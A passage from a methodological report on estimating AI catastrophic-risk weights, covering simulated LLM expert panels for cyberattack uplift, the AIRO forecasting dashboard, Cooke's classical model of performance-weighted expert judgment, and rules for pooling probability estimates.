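Lorenz and Fritz also withheld evidence to see whether the estimates got worse, as they should. Without the names of the AI systems and benchmarks, the correlation was −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 software flaws. A panel that guesses near the average of the scores it can see would be expected to produce a negative correlation, because hiding a high score lowers that average. With all the information, the correlation rose to 0.97 on Cybench and 0.92 on CyberGym. Most of the improvement came from the systems' names, and descriptions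 of the benchmarks hardly helped.

So the panels used what they knew about which AI systems are stronger. That knowledge is useful, but much is published about it and very little about how criminals would use a stronger system. The tests also used a single round of answers with no mediator, so they don't show whether the Delphi procedure improves a model's estimates. On CyberGym, the estimates were least accurate when the hidden system was better than every system the panel could see, which is the situation anyone setting weights for future AI faces.

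### Repeating the human cyber studies

Lorenz and Fritz compared the language models' answers with those of the human experts in the malware pilot. The pilot's two groups of experts had differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points across the five puzzles. The GPT-5.1 panel came within 5.0 points of Group A, the more worried group. The Opus 4.1 panel was 12.8 points from Group A, and its answers were generally higher.

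The GPT-5.1 panel is so close to Group A that it must be at least 11.6 points from Group B, so its results don't show that it agrees with human experts better than they agree with each other. The experts had disagreed about whether solving puzzles is good evidence of ability to do real criminal work. The model panels' ratings matched one side, but nothing in the exercise shows that this side was right.

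The panels also differed from both human groups on the puzzle that had taken the fastest human team about two hours. The models' estimates of the criminals' chance of success were 51–61%, compared with 30–39% for the humans. Some human experts had found this puzzle tedious rather than hard, but the models may have treated its long solving time as a sign of difficulty. This puzzle accounts for about half or more of GPT-5.1's total distance from Group A.

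Lorenz and Fritz then repeated the larger ransomware study. The model panels followed the human medians well on probabilities but not on counts. These were the median final answers for the most capable AI system in the study:

| Factor | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

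Multiplying the two rows gives 12,000 attempts a year for the human experts, about 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Opus 4.1. All else being equal, a builder who switched from GPT-5.1 to Opus 4.1 would estimate nearly 19 times as much harm from the same level of hacking skill.

The written reasons don't explain the gap. Both panels named the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a crowded criminal market, about equally often, but attached very different numbers to them. Across the whole study, Lorenz and Fritz sorted 1,862 human and machine explanations by the kinds of reasoning they contained. Once the panel and the question were known, the kinds of reasoning explained only about 2% more of the variation in the estimates. Readable reasons are one attraction of a simulated panel, but here they were a poor guide to the estimates.

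### The ambiguous ransom question

One disagreement did have a clear explanation. The ransomware worksheet gave the share of victims who pay as 30% and their average payment as $550,000. The task was then to estimate the average ransom across all successful attacks. The human experts read this as the average among victims who pay and started from $550,000. Four of the five personas in each model panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000.

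The models' reading was reasonable given the wording, but the risk model has a separate factor for the chance that a victim pays. If it applied that 30% chance to an answer that already included it, the ransom would fall to about $50,000 per attack, which would also lower the weight for hacking.

Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the models' reasoning traces, which a model produces before its final answer. The calculation also appeared in the GPT-5.1 panel's written explanations, but the Opus 4.1 panel's explanations described only modest increases. When Lorenz and Fritz specified that the question concerned victims who pay, all ten personas started within 6% of $550,000. GPT-5.1's estimates then stayed within 6% of the human median at every capability level. Opus 4.1's estimates still rose to 1.7 times the human figure at the top level, so that part of the gap was a real difference in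 its estimates.

In the malware pilot, the organisers learned of misreadings only after the workshop. Organisers can look for such confusion in a trial run with a simulated panel and fix the wording before any human expert sees it. This may be the best use of these panels at present, because it doesn't depend on their estimates being accurate.

The same case shows how mediation can make an estimate worse. One Opus 4.1 persona had read the question as the organisers intended and answered $575,000. After the mediator reported that one expert's answer was notably higher than the rest, the persona cut its answer to $275,000. Its stated reason was "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." The corresponding GPT-5.1 persona kept its answer and pointed out that the others might be mixing up two quantities.

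Language models can also update an old study by rerunning it with new evidence. Lorenz and Fritz had GPT-5.1 repeat a 2019 assessment of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. Adding measurements made after 2018 lowered its median estimates by 11–28%. The measurements showed ice loss within a fraction of a millimetre of its earlier trend, yet the median for 2300 under strong warming fell by 237 millimetres. Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that a change of this size was right, and the model may have overreacted to the new data.

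### Model estimators for nine kinds of attack

Murray and colleagues had already used simulated experts for eight of the nine kinds of attack in their cyber study. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five personas and ran only one round, because a second had made little difference in early trials. A human specialist checked all the results for implausible values.

Murray and colleagues compared the simulated experts with human ones on the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, were often lower, by as much as 70%. When multiplied together, the human estimates implied a much larger increase in total harm than the simulated ones, in places more than ten times larger. Murray and colleagues warn that their totals for the other eight kinds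 of attack may therefore be too low.

A builder can't correct for this just by scaling the quantities up, because Sonnet 4.5's were too low by human standards and Opus 4.1's were far too high, although both models come from Anthropic. The prompts also differed, so it isn't clear whether the models or the prompts caused the reversal.

The simulated experts sometimes assigned less harm to a more capable system. This can't be right, because the prompt specified that a system able to solve a hard task could also solve all the easier ones. The simulated experts may have judged each task's relevance to the attack instead of what the whole system could do. Murray and colleagues add that the human experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have led them to give steadily rising estimates. Estimates that rise and then fall are hard to turn into a single weight.

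For two kinds of attack, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected harm with the AI of late 2025 was below the baseline without AI. This was partly because some of the simulated experts argued that AI tools would mislead attackers or slow them down. There was also a statistical cause, which was that the baseline ranges often stretched much further upwards than downwards, and the simulated experts replaced them with narrow, symmetrical ones.

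This can lower the mean even when an expert expects more harm. In the earlier example, with between 5 and 60 criminal groups and a most likely value of 10, the mean was 17.5. Suppose a simulated expert thinks AI will attract more criminal groups, and raises the most likely value to 12 with a range from 8 to 16. The mean then falls by almost a third, to 12.

### Why a narrow spread isn't confidence

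The simulated experts also varied less than the human ones. Close agreement among people can mean that several lines of evidence support the same conclusion. Five instances of one model have the same training and mostly the same information, so their agreement is much weaker evidence.

In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz measured how much estimates varied between personas and between models. In the first round, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After mediation, the personas on one model were only 0.5 points apart, but the models were still 4.4 points apart. A builder who saw only one model's final answers might think the estimate was accurate to within half a point and miss the much larger disagreement between models.

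The personas seem to add little. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the malware pilot with five identical superforecaster personas instead of the five specialist ones, the average estimates changed by 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1. They recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round spread and the differences between models. This method could still understate the uncertainty, because companies train their models on much of the same text.

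Human experts also became less certain as the AI systems in the questions became more capable. Murray and colleagues found that the human estimates of total harm included more and more extreme values as capability increased, as one would expect for systems nobody has seen yet. The simulated experts' estimates showed no such pattern.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The panels so far all estimated parts of a cyberattack, but in September 2026 a larger project began asking language models to forecast catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard that reports the median forecast of four leading models. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026),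 the models make new forecasts every week. Each chooses its own web searches, reads the sources, and submits probabilities with a short explanation.

The models estimate the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, both from any cause and from AI in particular, for dates from six months ahead to 2100. They also forecast AI-enabled loss of human control and the total harm from human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misaligned AI. Either deaths or financial damage can meet the threshold in the harm questions, for example 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. This equates one death with $2.2 million, about a quarter of the value implied by the bioterrorism report's figures.

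The institute had put similar questions to the human experts on its monthly panel a few months earlier:

| Forecast | AIRO models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The models estimate a higher total risk than the human experts do, and AI accounts for a larger share of it in the models' estimates. Dividing the median AI risk for 2050 by the median total risk gives a share of about 71% for the models and 48% for the human experts.

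The forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of the four forecasts was 6%, so the middle two must both lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. Opus 5's forecast is therefore well below the other three, including that of Fable 5.1, which is also from Anthropic. The median doesn't show this disagreement, and it could shift considerably when a new model replaces an old one, even if nothing in the world has changed.

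AIRO's conditional forecasts come closer to marginal harm. Each model predicts the highest score that any AI system will have in six months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median prediction for 10 March 2027 was 176. Each model then forecasts the risk again, assuming a top score that it gives only a one-in-four chance of being beaten. Under that assumption, the forecast chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%.

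The index measures general capability, so this method can't provide separate weights for hacking, biology and AI research. Some of the increase in risk may also not come from capability, since a surprisingly high score could be a sign of heavier investment or a fiercer race between companies, and either might add to the risk by itself. But the method would work with narrower measures. The institute could ask the same models about a high score on a hacking test, then on a biology test, and compare the results.

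### Accuracy on ordinary forecasts

The case for taking AIRO seriously depends largely on how well AI systems forecast other things, and they have improved quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms.

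The superforecasters' predictions date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the comparison uses people who worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable over time.

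Another problem is that the benchmark's questions from prediction platforms come with the current market price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the forecasters on the benchmark had done worse than that price, and that none, including Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters, had reliably beaten it. A system can therefore score well by staying close to the price, but an AI catastrophe in 2050 has no comparable price to copy.

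Live contests avoid the problem of old human forecasts. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, so adding models to a simulated panel won't necessarily improve it. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

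The best AI systems are about as accurate as very good human forecasters on ordinary questions. Most of those questions resolve within months, and many concern things with a long record of data, whereas data on catastrophes are extremely sparse. Superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* thought that AI does best on short-term questions with plenty of data and struggles where data are sparse.

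Accuracy on short-range questions doesn't determine a forecaster's estimate of catastrophic risk. Specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had similar short-range accuracy, but the specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and the superforecasters put it at 2.13%. AIRO's figure is 12.3%, almost the same as the specialists', although its models are roughly as accurate as superforecasters. This may be partly because the models search the web, where the tournament's results are available. A builder who averaged AIRO with a human panel might therefore count some of the same opinions twice.

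A better test would be a question like the one about novices in the laboratory, which human forecasters got badly wrong. Organisers could ask simulated panels to predict the result of the next such trial before it ends, and would learn within months how well the models judge uplift. Judging uplift is much closer to setting a risk weight than predicting a market price or a benchmark score is.

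## Testing experts on questions with known answers

Human panels need that kind of test too. The panels on hacking, biology and catastrophe included some people with good forecasting records, but the organisers pooled the answers without first checking who was accurate on closely related questions. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method called the classical model that starts with such a check. Experts answer the study's main questions along with seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. The organisers then apply performance weighting, which gives experts who did well on the seed questions more influence on the pooled answer and may give those who did badly none. An expert's weight is different from a risk weight, but it can change a risk weight considerably.

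### How the classical model scores an expert

For each seed question, an expert gives three numbers. The expert should believe there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the lowest number, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall in the bottom interval, 45% in each of the two middle ones, and 5% in the top one.

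Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, measure how far an expert's results depart from those shares:

T = 2N · Σ s·ln(s/p)

Here N is the number of seed questions, s is the observed share of true values in an interval, and p is the expected share (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 or 0.05). The sum runs over the four intervals, and an empty interval adds nothing. T is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge.

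The calibration score is the p-value of T, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. It comes from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, because the four shares must add up to 1 and so only three can vary freely.

Experts could score well on calibration with ranges too wide to be of any use, so the model also has an information score. The organisers find the smallest range that covers every expert's numbers and the true value, then usually extend it by 10% at each end. If r is the fraction of that range that an interval takes up, the expert's information on the question is

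I = Σ p·ln(p/r)

and the information score is the average over all the seed questions. Suppose the full range for a question about yearly cybercrime losses runs from $0 to $100 billion. An expert who answers 20, 40 and 60 gets 0.56, and one who answers 30, 40 and 50 gets 1.15. Halving the width of the range roughly doubles the score.

The weight of each expert is proportional to

C × I if C ≥ α, and 0 otherwise

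where C is the calibration score, I is the information score and α is a cut-off. The organisers try different cut-offs and keep the one that gives the pooled answer the highest product of calibration and information on the seed questions.

Calibration affects this product far more than information does, because calibration scores within a panel can differ by a factor of thousands. Information mostly separates experts who are about equally well calibrated. Cooke also gave a proof, which depends on having a cut-off, that experts maximise their expected weight over many questions by stating what they really believe.

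### An example with ten questions

Suppose a cautious expert and a confident expert each answer ten seed questions. For the cautious expert, the true values fall 1, 4, 5 and 0 across the four intervals. Perfect calibration would put 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 there on average, so this is about as close as whole numbers allow. The sum is

0.1·ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4·ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.45) ≈ 0.075

Multiplying by 20 gives a T of 1.50 and a calibration score of about 0.68.

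For the confident expert, the true values fall 3, 3, 2 and 2 across the four intervals. Half of them are outside the expert's ranges, which should have contained nine out of ten. T is 10.6, and the calibration score is about 0.014.

If the cautious expert has an information score of 0.56 and the confident expert has one of 1.15, multiplying these by their calibration scores gives 0.38 and 0.016. The cautious expert then gets 96% of the weight and the confident one 4%. With any calibration cut-off above 0.014, the confident expert would get no weight.

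Suppose both experts estimate the chance that criminals with a strong language model can create working malware. The cautious expert says 38% and the confident one says 70%, much as the two groups in the malware pilot did for the hardest puzzle. With equal weights, the pooled estimate is 54%, which is 29 points above the 25% baseline. With performance weights, it is 39%, or 14 points above. Ten answers to other questions therefore reduce the estimated uplift, and with it the risk weight for hacking, by about half.

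### Performance weighting against equal weighting

Cooke and Goossens collected 45 panels on subjects such as volcanoes, nuclear accidents and food poisoning. In 27 of them, performance weighting scored better than both equal weighting and the best single expert. In 15, one expert received all the weight, so the pooled answer was that person's. Equal weighting scored best in one panel.

The panel closest in subject to AI risk consisted of 13 information security experts. Performance weighting scored 1.22 on the product of calibration and information, compared with 0.72 for equal weighting. Equal weighting was slightly better calibrated (0.80 against 0.71), but its ranges were much wider.

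These comparisons favour performance weighting in two ways. The organisers tested the pooled answers on the same questions they had used to set the weights. They also scored those answers by multiplying calibration by information, the same formula they had used for the weights, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out.

Cooke and his colleagues answered the first objection by holding some questions back. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) calculated the weights in 33 newer studies from 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. They did this for every possible split. Performance weighting was ahead in 26 studies, compared with 32 when they used the same questions for both. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification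 and weighting*, extended this to 49 studies, and performance weighting was ahead in 42. A result that lopsided would be extremely unlikely if the two methods were equally good.

Performance weighting's advantage comes entirely from its narrower ranges. On the questions held back, its average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting, where perfect calibration would average 0.5. For most engineering problems, a much narrower range is well worth that small loss in calibration. It may not be worth it for someone setting risk weights, because much of the expected harm from AI may lie in extreme outcomes that a narrow range leaves out.

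Colson and Cooke also cite evidence that doesn't rely on Cooke's own measure, an analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues of 75 million predictions on held-back questions. In 74% of them, the middle estimate from performance weighting was closer to the truth than the one from equal weighting. These predictions are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from splitting the same few dozen studies in many different ways.

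Cooke and colleagues also compared both methods with the common practice of averaging experts' best guesses. That practice typically produced errors 1.65 times as large as those from performance weighting, and 1.46 times as large as those from giving experts' full ranges equal weight. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges and pooling them. Performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about a tenth, so a builder with no suitable seed questions could still get most of the benefit.

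### The critics and Cooke's replies

Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether the advantage would hold on new questions. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the question he had removed. Performance weighting did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies but no significant advantage across a larger set of 40.

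Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and it lands heads five times and tails five times. The experts have done equally well, so they get equal weights and the pooled forecast is 50%. If an analyst removes one of the tails, the expert who favours heads appears four times as good. The pooled chance of tails then falls to 32%, although the removed toss that the forecast has to predict was tails. Removing a head causes the opposite error. Over ten tosses, the pooled forecast appears about a hundred times less likely to be right than it was with all the data.

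Holding back a fifth of the questions reduces the bias, but the example also shows how much a single answer can matter when there are only ten. In real studies, Colson and Cooke found that removing one question could change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more.

Other critics doubted that the differences between experts reflect lasting skill. Someone might score badly because they were tired or because the questions didn't suit them. To test this, Cooke and colleagues created 1,000 imaginary panels for each study by randomly shuffling the real experts' answers to each question among them. If only luck separated the experts, the real panel's average calibration score would be higher than 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was higher in 20. The researchers estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

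This is good evidence that experts differ in skill on seed questions. It can't show that the same people are better on the study's main questions, because nobody knows those answers. Cooke and Goossens concede that this doubt is "likely to be with us for some time". They ask whoever commissioned the study to decide whether an expert who was badly wrong on every checkable question should have as much influence as one who was right.

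### Too few questions, and questions too much alike

Ten seed questions are a very small test. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. The newer studies in Cooke's collection that Colson and Cooke analysed used between 7 and 17 seed questions.

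Most gaps between experts are far larger than 0.1 in relative terms, so a short test can identify the worst performers. It is much worse at ranking the good ones, because a perfectly calibrated expert's calibration score is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If two experts are both perfectly calibrated, there is an even chance that one scores at least double the other, and a one in ten chance that one scores at least ten times as much.

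A 2018 study of melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions, seven experts each received no weight with some sets and all of the weight with others. They write that their tests support performance weighting (PW) as a method, "but not a specific PW combination", so the tests don't validate the particular set of weights that someone building risk weights would need.

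Adding more questions helps less if they are all alike. The chi-squared calculation assumes that each seed question is a separate piece of evidence. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) examines what happens when one cause affects many answers. Suppose experts estimate the number of terrorist attacks in eight regions, and violence then rises everywhere. All eight true values may land above an expert's ranges, making the expert appear to have made eight mistakes instead of one. In the paper's simulations, the usual calculation gave up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts a score below 0.05, when only 5% should have scored that low.

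Real panels have the same problem. In one on political violence, 21 seed questions contained about as much information as 11 independent ones. In another on terrorism and conflict, 18 questions contained about as much as 13 independent ones. These figures depend on which questions the analyst treats as related, and the figure for the 21 questions could range from about 8 to 15. Calleo also calculates that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no set of questions, however large, can contain more information than about 15 independent ones.

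Allowing for this on the political violence panel reduced one person's share of the weight from 98% to 85%, but nearly everyone's calibration was still poor. The same problem weakens the tests on held-out questions. If a global rise in violence affects both the questions used to set the weights and those used to test them, experts who happened to be right about that rise will do well on both.

In Calleo's simulations, weights with the best-scoring cut-off did little or no better than equal weights on new questions. Weights without a cut-off reduced the error by 13% to 19%. The cut-off usually gave nearly all the weight to one or two experts, which discarded useful information from the rest. The simulated panels had only eight members, so real panels may behave differently. Still, a builder with few seed questions has good reason to try the weights without a cut-off.

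### What could serve as seed questions for AI catastrophe

Seed questions have to come from the experts' own field. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* describes an early experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution did better than their students on technical questions but no better on general knowledge. General-knowledge questions would therefore reveal little about which experts understand malware.

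Benchmark results are the easiest to use because new scores come out often and experts can forecast the best score on a given date as a range. But these forecasts mainly test whether an expert can predict the speed of AI progress, not whether they know how much harm a given level of skill would cause. The results are also closely correlated, since one unexpectedly good model can raise the scores on a dozen benchmarks in the same month.

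Incident counts are closer to harm, but experts may not know what determines them. Cooke and Goossens describe a study of space debris that used yearly numbers of new debris particles as seed questions. The experts didn't know the figures for individual years and assumed steady growth, but the actual numbers varied randomly. An expert on ransomware gangs might likewise not know how many AI incidents a database will record next year, because that depends partly on who reports them.

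Cybercrime losses are measured in dollars, like the ransomware model's results. But the FBI publishes one total a year, so collecting ten independent data points would take a decade. Splitting the total by type of crime would give more questions, though a single wave of fraud could raise losses in several categories at once. Reported losses also include crimes that have nothing to do with AI.

A Dutch study of dike failures suggests a better approach. Its experts estimated how far real water levels would differ from predicted ones during floods more than 3.5 metres above the baseline. The seed questions covered the same differences at around 2 metres, where measurements existed. A panel on AI risk could similarly use questions about ransomware attacks that cost millions to test experts' judgment about attacks that would cost billions. This makes sense if large disasters develop in the same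 way as small ones, as they may well with ransomware. It is less convincing for an AI system that escapes human control, because people kept or regained control in every small incident so far.

For biology, the laboratory trial with novices is the closest yet to a seed question about uplift. One trial can't show which forecasters are reliably better, but a series of them could. For loss of control, researchers could use the cruxes that Rosenberg and colleagues collected, since both sides agreed in advance that the answers should change their estimates. Many of these cruxes are yes-or-no questions. In the version of the classical model for such questions, experts assign events to probability levels such as 10% or 20%, but Cooke and Goossens prefer ranges.

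Some existing surveys could be scored this way without any new questions. Murphy and colleagues' monthly panel already asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles on many numerical questions, so the formula for T would use an expected share of 0.25 for each of the four intervals. But someone who places the middle half of a range well can still badly misjudge the extremes, where catastrophes lie.

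If no seed questions seem relevant, Cooke and Goossens advise replacing performance weighting with a more modest goal, such as surveying the range of opinion. A builder could then end up weighting experts by performance for hacking but equally for loss of control. Part of the difference between the two risk weights would then come from the methods instead of the risks.

### AI questions from the 2022 tournament

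The 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament could have served as seeds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI systems actually achieved:

| Result | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
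| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The specialists gave the four actual results probabilities between 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. All four results reflect the same surprise, that AI improved faster than expected. If they count as one question, they favour the specialists by about three to one. A builder who weighted the groups' estimates in that proportion would put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 9.5%, compared with 7.1% under equal weights. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1, and the estimate would be 11.9%.

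Questions on climate technology had the opposite result. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the specialists' error was larger. In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. So a test that uses only AI benchmarks can't distinguish good judgment from a general tendency to expect rapid change.

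Across all resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could explain. Members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Yet individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to assume the current trend would continue. The institute says this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

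The institute found that forecasters' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Weighting these forecasters by accuracy is therefore unlikely to move the pooled estimate consistently towards either the worried or the sceptical side. But 38 questions, only some of them about AI, are a weak test of judgment about 2100, so the result doesn't show that both sides are equally likely to be right. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

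### A Millennium Prize problem, solved early

A more recent forecasting question already has an answer. In 2025 Murphy and colleagues asked their panel whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven famous mathematical problems in 2000, and only one had been solved. The median expert gave a 60% chance. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

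It happened in September 2026. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI agents, to the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

The result favours the experts who gave high probabilities, but only moderately. The Brier score, for which lower is better, is 0.04 for a forecast of 81%, 0.16 for 60% and 0.49 for 30%. If a builder had trusted two experts equally beforehand, and one forecast 81% and the other 30%, this result would justify giving the first about 73% of the weight. A single result can't show whether 60% was a good forecast, because checking calibration takes many forecasts.

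The early date is more surprising than the solution. If the experts thought AI had the same chance each year until 2040 of solving a problem that was still unsolved, forecasts of 81%, 60% and 30% would imply chances of about 10%, 6% and 2% for the first year. The result would then favour the expert at 81% over the one at 30% by 4.5 to 1 instead of 2.7 to 1. But the forecasts for 2040 don't show how the experts spread their probabilities over the years, so nobody can fairly score them on the timing.

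Using this question as a seed now would also be unfair to the sceptics. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve as "yes" at any time but as "no" only in 2040. If organisers score only the questions that have resolved so far, most will be about events that happened, and the people who gave high probabilities to everything will look best. Organisers can avoid this by asking for separate probabilities for several dates, such as the end of 2026, 2030 and 2040, and scoring every question on each date whether or not the event has happened.

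## Combining many estimates into one

After choosing equal or performance-based weights for the experts, organisers still need a formula, called a pooling rule, to combine the answers into one number. Panels in this field use different rules. Saeri and colleagues reported means, for example, while the Forecasting Research Institute usually reports medians. Changing the rule changes the estimated uplift in the malware pilot by about a third, and it can change the estimate for AI catastrophe sixfold.

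### The main pooling rules

The arithmetic mean, or linear pool, is the sum of the estimates divided by their number:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n

The median is the middle estimate when all the estimates are put in order, or the average of the middle two if there is an even number. For a trimmed mean, the organisers drop the same number of estimates from each end and average the rest.

The geometric mean of odds uses odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. The organisers convert each probability to odds, multiply the odds together, take the nth root and convert back:

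o = p ÷ (1 − p)

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds ÷ (1 + pooled odds)

This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds (log-odds), so many papers call it logarithmic pooling. Some forecasters then extremise the result by raising the pooled odds to a power γ greater than 1, which moves the probability further from 50%.

The table applies these rules to two sets of estimates. The first is the final answers from the malware pilot for the hardest puzzle (70%, 70%, 75%, 38% and 38%). The second is the median forecasts of the concerned and sceptical groups at the end of the 2023 project on AI catastrophe (20% and 0.12%).

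| Pooling rule | Malware pilot | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 58.2% | 10.1% |
| Median | 70% | 10.1% |
| Trimmed mean (one dropped from each end) | 59.3% | – |
| Geometric mean of odds | 59.0% | 1.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised with γ = 1.5 | 63.3% | 0.23% |

For the malware pilot, the five log-odds are about 0.85, 0.85, 1.10, −0.49 and −0.49. Their average is 0.36, which converts to odds of 1.44 and a probability of 59.0%. For AI catastrophe, the two odds are 0.25 and 0.0012. Their product is about 0.0003, and its square root gives combined odds of 0.0173, or a probability of 1.7%.

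The mean and the geometric mean of odds are nearly equal for malware, but the median is much higher because three of the five experts were in the more worried group. The median implies an uplift of 45 percentage points over the 25% baseline, while the mean implies 33. If two more experts had answered 38%, the median would have fallen to 38%, but the mean would have fallen only to 52.4%. The median protects well against a single strange answer, but it can jump when a panel splits into two camps of similar size.

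### Small probabilities and distant opinions

The choice between the mean and the geometric mean of odds matters most when the probabilities are small and far apart. Small probabilities are almost equal to their odds, so the choice is then between an arithmetic and a geometric mean. If one of two estimates is r times the other, the arithmetic mean is larger by a factor of

(1 + r) ÷ (2√r)

This factor is 1.06 when r is 2, 1.7 when r is 10, 5 when r is 100 and 16 when r is 1,000. Estimates in the middle of the scale can't differ by such large factors. The mean of 10% and 50%, for example, is 30%, and their geometric mean of odds is 25%.

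Individual forecasts in the 2023 project ranged from 0.0001% to 55%. Pooling those two extremes gives 27.5% with the arithmetic mean and 0.11% with the geometric mean of odds, a 250-fold difference.

A much smaller difference than that can change which risk ranks first. Suppose the concerned and sceptical groups had both put some other risk at 5%, which both rules would leave unchanged. The builder would then rate AI catastrophe as twice as likely as the other risk using the mean, but only a third as likely using the geometric mean of odds. So a builder who uses the geometric mean of odds reduces the weight of contested risks compared with agreed ones, perhaps without meaning to. For AI, experts disagree most about the most extreme outcomes.

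### Shared and separate evidence

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each rule for combining estimates gives exactly the right answer. Averaging is right when each estimate describes a different case and only one of those cases applies. Suppose there are two equally likely theories about how criminals use AI. If malware succeeds 70% of the time under one and 38% under the other, its overall chance of success is 54%.

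Averaging is wrong when each expert knows something that the others don't. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Every bias is equally likely at first, so an expert who has seen one flip land heads puts the chance of heads on tomorrow's flip at two thirds. If two experts saw the same flip, their average is correct. If they saw different flips and both landed heads, the correct answer is three quarters. Averaging their estimates still gives two thirds, but extremising with γ of about 1.6 gives three quarters.

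Multiplying the two experts' odds would give 80%, which is too high even though the experts saw different flips. Both flips are evidence about the same unknown bias, so the information they provide partly overlaps.

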